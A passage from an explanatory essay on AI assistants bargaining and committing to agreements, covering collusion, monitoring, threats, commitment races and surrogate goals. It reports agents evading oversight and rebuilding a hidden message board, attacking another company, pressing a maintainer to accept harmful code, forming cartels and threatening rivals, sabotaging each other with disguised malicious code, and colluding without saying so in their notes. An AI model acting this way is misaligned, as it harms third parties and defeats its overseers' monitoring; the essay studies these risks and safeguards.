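- During a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a channel that nobody had meant them to use, and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI later cleared away their message board without realising what it was, and the agents set it up again.
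- In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs. The model also pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code.
- In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used a team of Claude agents for espionage. These agents were working for the people who directed them, at the expense of everyone else.

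The first case is the most worrying for collective agreements. As far as is publicly known, none of the agents tried to stop the others or report them. However, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring and used models that refused fewer requests, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary assistants would do this.

OpenAI believes that training agents to work as helpers under a lead agent taught them to defer to other agents. An assistant with that habit might follow the group when it should represent its user. But training agents to stand up to each other can backfire too. According to Anderson, after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and do well in business, Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run vending businesses. Leaving this training out of a later model removed the behaviour.

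### What the remedies cost

Using different models is the remedy closest to Drexler's advice, but it doesn't work reliably in pricing. Across all of Lee's mixed markets, sellers captured 31% of the extra monopoly profit, compared with 40% in single-model markets, and the difference could be due to chance. The combination of Gemini and Claude did worse than single-model markets. The market with all four models was close to competitive, but Lee tested seven mixtures, so that result could be partly luck. Mixing different kinds of algorithm may do better. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a much simpler learning program, prices stayed within 2–8% of the competitive level.

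Diversity also makes useful agreements harder to reach. Assistants with different ideas of fairness may fail to agree, and giving everyone the same model is one of the simplest ways to put users on an equal footing. It may therefore be best to require diversity among agents that compete as sellers or check each other's work, and to allow a common model when people negotiate over something they share.

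If every collective agreement had to appear in a public register before it took effect, buyers could object to a price floor, while a fishery pact would lose little. Some deals would suffer because publication could reveal business secrets or what a party was willing to concede. Publishing everything, including each party's prices, would be a mistake. Anthropic's agents used a public board to match prices, and a cartel can use posted prices to catch members who undercut it. A fishery also needs to know who has exceeded the quota, but the skippers could report their landings to an inspector, who would publish only the fleet's total and the names of those who broke the rules.

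Outside monitors can help if they have the power to act. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an external enforcement system reduced collusion between AI sellers, but an instruction not to collude didn't. Instructions may work for some models, since GPT-5-mini responded to one in a test by Keppo and colleagues.

A monitor should compare prices with costs as well as read the agents' reasoning. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied nine models, and even the one whose stated reasoning best matched how it set prices kept them above the competitive level. In Lee's markets, the GPT agents almost never mentioned collusion or cooperation in their notes, yet four of them together charged the highest prices. Authorities can automate some of this monitoring, and the CMA (2026) already uses AI agents to look for breaches.

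Monitoring also flags harmless agreements. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agreements between assistants are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 18 harmful agreements and 49 harmless ones. If a flag blocks an agreement until somebody investigates it, many harmless agreements will miss their deadlines. The monitor also needs access to confidential talks, and it should run on a different model from the agents it monitors so that it doesn't share their blind spots.

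Banning private channels would at least have stopped Anthropic's agents from negotiating price floors in secret. But a ban would also remove the most promising way to settle large agreements, in which each assistant privately tells a mediator what its user could accept. Competition law already gives reason to be suspicious of this design, because a mediator that gathers confidential information from rivals and recommends terms to each of them does much the same job as the software in the Atlantic City case.

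A sensible compromise is to forbid private messages between competitors' assistants but let each assistant talk privately to a mediator with a narrow task. In a fishery, the mediator could receive catch records and recommend quotas, but it would have no information about prices and no say over them. The buyers could appoint a biologist to check that the fish need protecting.

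## Could binding commitments be used for threats or fix a bad deal for good?

Agreements can also harm the people who sign them. Someone may sign because another party has threatened them, or sign willingly and learn later that the deal was a mistake. Assistants that can't break their word could make both problems worse, because they would have to carry out their threats and keep to bad deals.

### How a threat changes the split

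Suppose two parties can share 100 points if they agree, and get nothing if they don't. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each of them 50. Now suppose the first party finds a way to hurt the second, which would cost the first party 10 points and the second 50. If it can commit to doing this whenever the talks fail, the disagreement point moves from 0 each to −10 and −50. If the first party gets x points, the product of the gains is

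(x + 10)(150 − x),

which is largest when x is 70. The first party now gets 70 and the second gets 30, although nobody has carried out the threat.

A threat shifts the split by half the difference between what the victim would lose and what the threatener would lose, here (50 − 10)/2 = 20 points. If the second party can make the same threat in return, the split goes back to 50/50. But if the talks fail, each side now loses 60 points instead of getting nothing.

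The threat works only if the second party believes it. Once the talks have failed, the first party would lose 10 points and gain nothing by carrying it out, so it would back down if it were free to choose. An assistant that can prove it will keep its word can make the threat believable, so the "airtight proof" that makes the tax deal possible would work just as well for a blackmailer.

The taxpayers in Nisan's story also bargain from a kind of threat. Their untraceable fraud would ruin the state, and Congress promises reasonable rates to make it stop. This threat is believable without any commitment, because each of them profits from cheating. But their assistants could also commit them all to keep cheating until Congress abolished some tax they dislike, even if most of them would rather pay it than see the government fall.

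An assistant could refuse to give in to threats. Yudkowsky's rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* does this by rejecting any unfair deal that leaves the other side better off than a fair one would. The second party would turn down 30 points because the first would get 70. If the first party knows this in advance, it has no reason to make the threat. But if it finds out after committing itself, it has to carry out the threat, and both sides lose.

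### The race to commit first

Each side therefore gains by committing before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

The outcome depends on whether the other side learns of a commitment before making its own. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource. Verifying a commitment takes time, so neither discovers that their demands conflict until both are bound.

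Suppose two assistants are dividing 100 points, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to lock in a demand for 60. If neither does, they get 50 each. If only one does, the other accepts 40. If both do, the deal fails and they get nothing. Let q be the chance that the other side locks in its demand. Locking in is worth 60(1 − q) on average, and holding back is worth 40q + 50(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 0.2. In the outcome where both sides behave alike, each therefore locks in a fifth of the time, and the deal fails 4% of the time. The results get much worse if the assistants can lock in larger demands:

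| Demand | Chance that each side locks it in | Chance that the deal fails | Average points for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Without the power to commit, they would have taken 50 each. Assistants that run on the same model may do even worse, because they tend to make the same move at the same time. When Anthropic let agents communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on one strategy and defected simultaneously, which ruined their scores.

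Two AIs can clash even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two that only want to resist bullies, so each commits to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. But one defines a fair share by Nash's rule and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. For the two farms that shared a well, Nash's rule gave the first farm 40 barrels and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gave it 29. If the first farm's assistant used Nash's rule, it could ask for 40 barrels and think that fair. The second farm's assistant, using the other rule, could see the same request as bullying and would then have to punish it.

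Even intelligent agents that foresee this may not wait to commit. Kokotajlo argues that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each benefits from committing before the others have finished. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but people also find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have carried out that threat, but an AI might be able to alter its own code so that it had to carry out its threats.

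Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big. A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid being influenced by the other side if it made its own commitment before predicting what the other side would do. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed solution could keep a clash from becoming a disaster if the two commitments overlap only slightly.

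An assistant could also make its demand conditional, and drop it if it learns that the other side has locked in an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni points out that others would know the assistant backs down, and could exploit this by making high demands.

### Making failure less harmful

Another approach is to accept that talks will sometimes fail and to limit the damage. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) studied *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however the agents would otherwise have bargained. For example, two countries that would go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as the war would have. They would avoid the deaths and destruction of fighting.

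A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Ben's business unless he leaves the local market. Ben tells his assistant to treat the rival burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, which is as likely to work and costs the same. If the assistant doesn't give in, the rival burns $100 and Ben's business is unharmed.

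In the 100-point example, a surrogate goal would leave the split at 70/30. The only change is that the second party would lose nothing, instead of 50, if the talks failed. Surrogate goals therefore protect people when someone carries out a threat, but they don't prevent extortion, which is why a threatener might accept them.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether the models responded to both in the same way. A prompt that explained the idea worked poorly. Two other methods did much better, and about equally well:

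- **Extra training.** The researchers trained a model to answer money-burning threats as models had answered the ordinary ones.
- **Three separate steps.** The model decided whether a message contained a money-burning threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and then answered the new version in a fresh conversation. At that point it couldn't see that the original threat was harmless, so it couldn't refuse for that reason.

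A surrogate goal shouldn't make an assistant waste effort on saving banknotes when nobody has made a threat. The researchers tested this in 1,216 further scenarios, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old, and they could only give in or refuse. A real assistant might respond to hostile advertisements with its own campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. The threatener also has to believe that the assistant cares about the money. Otherwise, the threatener will use the advertisements instead.

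### A fallback that both sides want

Both sides have to agree on a safe Pareto improvement, and they could argue over which one to use. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied this problem for programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting:

| Time slot | Value to the first user | Value to the second user |
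|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant expects the other to give way, both insist on their own user's favourite slot and no meeting is scheduled. The proposed solution is to add a fallback to each program. The program makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash and the other program has the same fallback, both switch to slot 3.

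Neither side loses bargaining power. The fallback applies only if the demands are incompatible, in which case both users get 1 instead of 0.

To avoid a dispute over the fallback, each program can offer a set of options. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each party will want to include options that together guarantee everyone a minimum. That minimum is what a party would get by giving in completely, which is its worst result in any efficient deal (one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off). *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two countries that can divide a territory worth 100 points or fight a war in which each loses 50. The guarantee would replace the war with an outcome at least as good for each country as peacefully giving up the whole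 territory.

The guarantee can't go much higher, because a country that could refuse every offer and still get 40 points would have little reason to compromise. If the fallback is no better for it than surrender, it gains nothing by holding out.

The proof assumes that both sides commit independently, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. It also assumes that neither side expects that offering a fallback will make the other bargain harder. This last assumption is doubtful, because people may take more risks when failure would be less harmful.

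In the earlier example, two assistants could each lock in a demand for 60 points. If a clash now costs each side 50 points, each locks in its demand only 10% of the time, and they average 49 points. A fallback that reduces the loss from 50 to zero makes the greedy demand safer, so each side locks it in 20% of the time. The average then falls to 48, leaving both sides slightly worse off than they were without the fallback.

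A safe Pareto improvement is therefore safe only if it doesn't change what the parties demand. DiGiovanni suggests requiring each party to make the same demands as it would if the other side had refused the fallback. Some researchers would also require a party's demands to match those it would have made if it had known about the refusal beforehand. Whether this stricter condition is necessary is an open question.

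DiGiovanni lists other weaknesses in the 2024 result. An AI might treat having a fallback as a sign that an agent will give in, and bargain harder with any agent that has one. One of the paper's algorithms also offers its fallback too freely, so other agents could exploit it, though this looks fairly easy to fix. The parties must also verify what a program would have done in situations that never arose, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

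DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to adopt such fallbacks anyway, unless the AIs or their developers rule out these fallbacks by mistake. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in a crisis if it couldn't reach a human. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case, and thinks it would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, because an AI that wanted to escape correction could claim that nobody was available.

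### Three agents fight over one program

In an Anthropic experiment, three agents had incompatible orders for the same program, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. Most of the experiment was what Anthropic calls a turf war, and the contest over programming languages was one of the more peaceful outcomes.

Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. Some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

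An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce only if all three agreed to a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a background program it had hidden from the others.

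The 98% figure is encouraging, but in some episodes a Mythos 5 agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. It could do this only because a lockout can be undone. If the agents had been able to bind themselves to keep their rivals out, as Kokotajlo fears, some of those truces could not have happened. The agents were also copies of one model, and rivals built by different companies might find it harder to make peace.

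### Deals that depend on not knowing

Even without threats, people can bind themselves to a deal that later turns out badly. They could reduce this risk by waiting until they know more, but Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good deals are possible only before then. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.) Home insurance is one such deal, because the owner and the insurer can both gain from a policy made before a fire, but afterwards it is too late to make one.

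In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of using advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will have 1. Each country values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. On that scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0. The gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each country should therefore prefer a guaranteed 101 units to the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000.

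The gain from a deal shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. In the table, the gain is the 10,000 units minus the least that the two countries would accept between them:

| Chance that the United States wins | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year one country will have a 90% chance of winning. Waiting until then would reduce the gain from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever country it is. If its chance of winning were 99%, the stronger country would insist on at least 91% of everything.

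Forethought adds that a world with two centres of power would be more diverse and would allow comparison and trade between different values. It also sees a place for private deals. For instance, a cautious person could give up part of a possible future fortune for a guaranteed minimum.

People who sign early may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. A few insiders became extremely rich. A similar mistake could be permanent if AI does most of the work and people can't earn back what they lost.

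A country may also break an early deal. Once it is confident of winning everything, it has a strong reason to do so, and sanctions would hardly matter to it. Forethought is unsure whether the two powers could solve this, though it is more hopeful than not. It favours allowing some early deals with safeguards, and considers a deal between great powers the most promising kind but also the hardest to achieve.

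The case for that deal depends heavily on how the two countries value resources. If a country's leaders valued them in direct proportion to the amount, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to them, and they would gain nothing by sharing. The leaders most eager to dominate the world would therefore be the least willing to sign. The example also leaves out everyone else. If two governments made a binding agreement to divide up the future, they could shut out the rest of the world for good.

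### What each safeguard costs

An expiry date is the simplest protection against lock-in. Forethought points out that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. They might not have signed without that provision.

But an expiry date reopens the deal after the parties have learned who is stronger. If the United States and China agreed to share resources for 20 years, and at the end one of them had a 99% chance of winning a contest, it could demand 91% of the resources in the next agreement. The first deal would then stop protecting the weaker country when it most needed protection. Both countries would also have reason to spend the last years preparing for the new talks, and the deal might collapse before it expired.

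A fixed end date does the most damage when the parties keep a deal only for the sake of future cooperation. In the earlier example, the two skippers each earn 3 a year if both keep to the quota, 5 by overfishing alone and 1 if both overfish. Without fines, their only defence is to stop cooperating after a breach. In the last year of a ten-year deal, there is no future cooperation to withhold, so both overfish. Both can foresee this in the ninth year, so they have nothing to lose by overfishing then, and the same reasoning carries back to the first year. Cooperation can last if the deal instead has some chance of ending each year, provided that chance is no more than 50%.

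A review clause could let a judge cancel a deal that was unwise given what people knew when they signed it. Forethought suggests the parties name a future AI model as the judge. The model would have to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck, and the side that lost out would have an incentive to blame bad judgement. Deals would also become less reliable the more willing the judge was to cancel them.

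Letting a supermajority end the agreement has a similar drawback. Suppose 1,000 farms promise to share the losses from a flood that will hit 100 of them, and a two-thirds vote can dissolve the agreement. After the flood, the 900 dry farms can vote to end it before they pay. To prevent this, the threshold would have to be above 90%. But then 850 farms couldn't end the agreement if it turned out to harm them. The farms could let a vote cancel cover for future floods only, which would work for risks that recur. It wouldn't help with something that happens once, such as one country gaining a decisive advantage.

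A trial period during which anyone may leave can reveal practical faults. One season would show a fishing fleet whether its harbour scales work. But people can behave well in a trial and still break their promises later, when they have more to lose by keeping them. Some steps are also hard to undo. A taxpayer who files an honest return during a trial year has told the tax authority about income that it can look for the following year. And if the event people are insuring against happens during the trial, those who fared better can leave.

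Limiting the stakes may be a better compromise. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual share of future resources. If this limit applied to the deal between the United States and China, the winner would keep 9,000 units and give the loser 1,000. On Forethought's assumptions, each country would value that deal as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an even split. Committing a tenth of the resources would provide nearly three-fifths of the benefit of an even split, because the first units matter most to a country that would otherwise have almost nothing. The winner would also have less to gain by breaking its promise, but it would still control nine-tenths of everything, so the limit would do little to stop one power from dominating the world.
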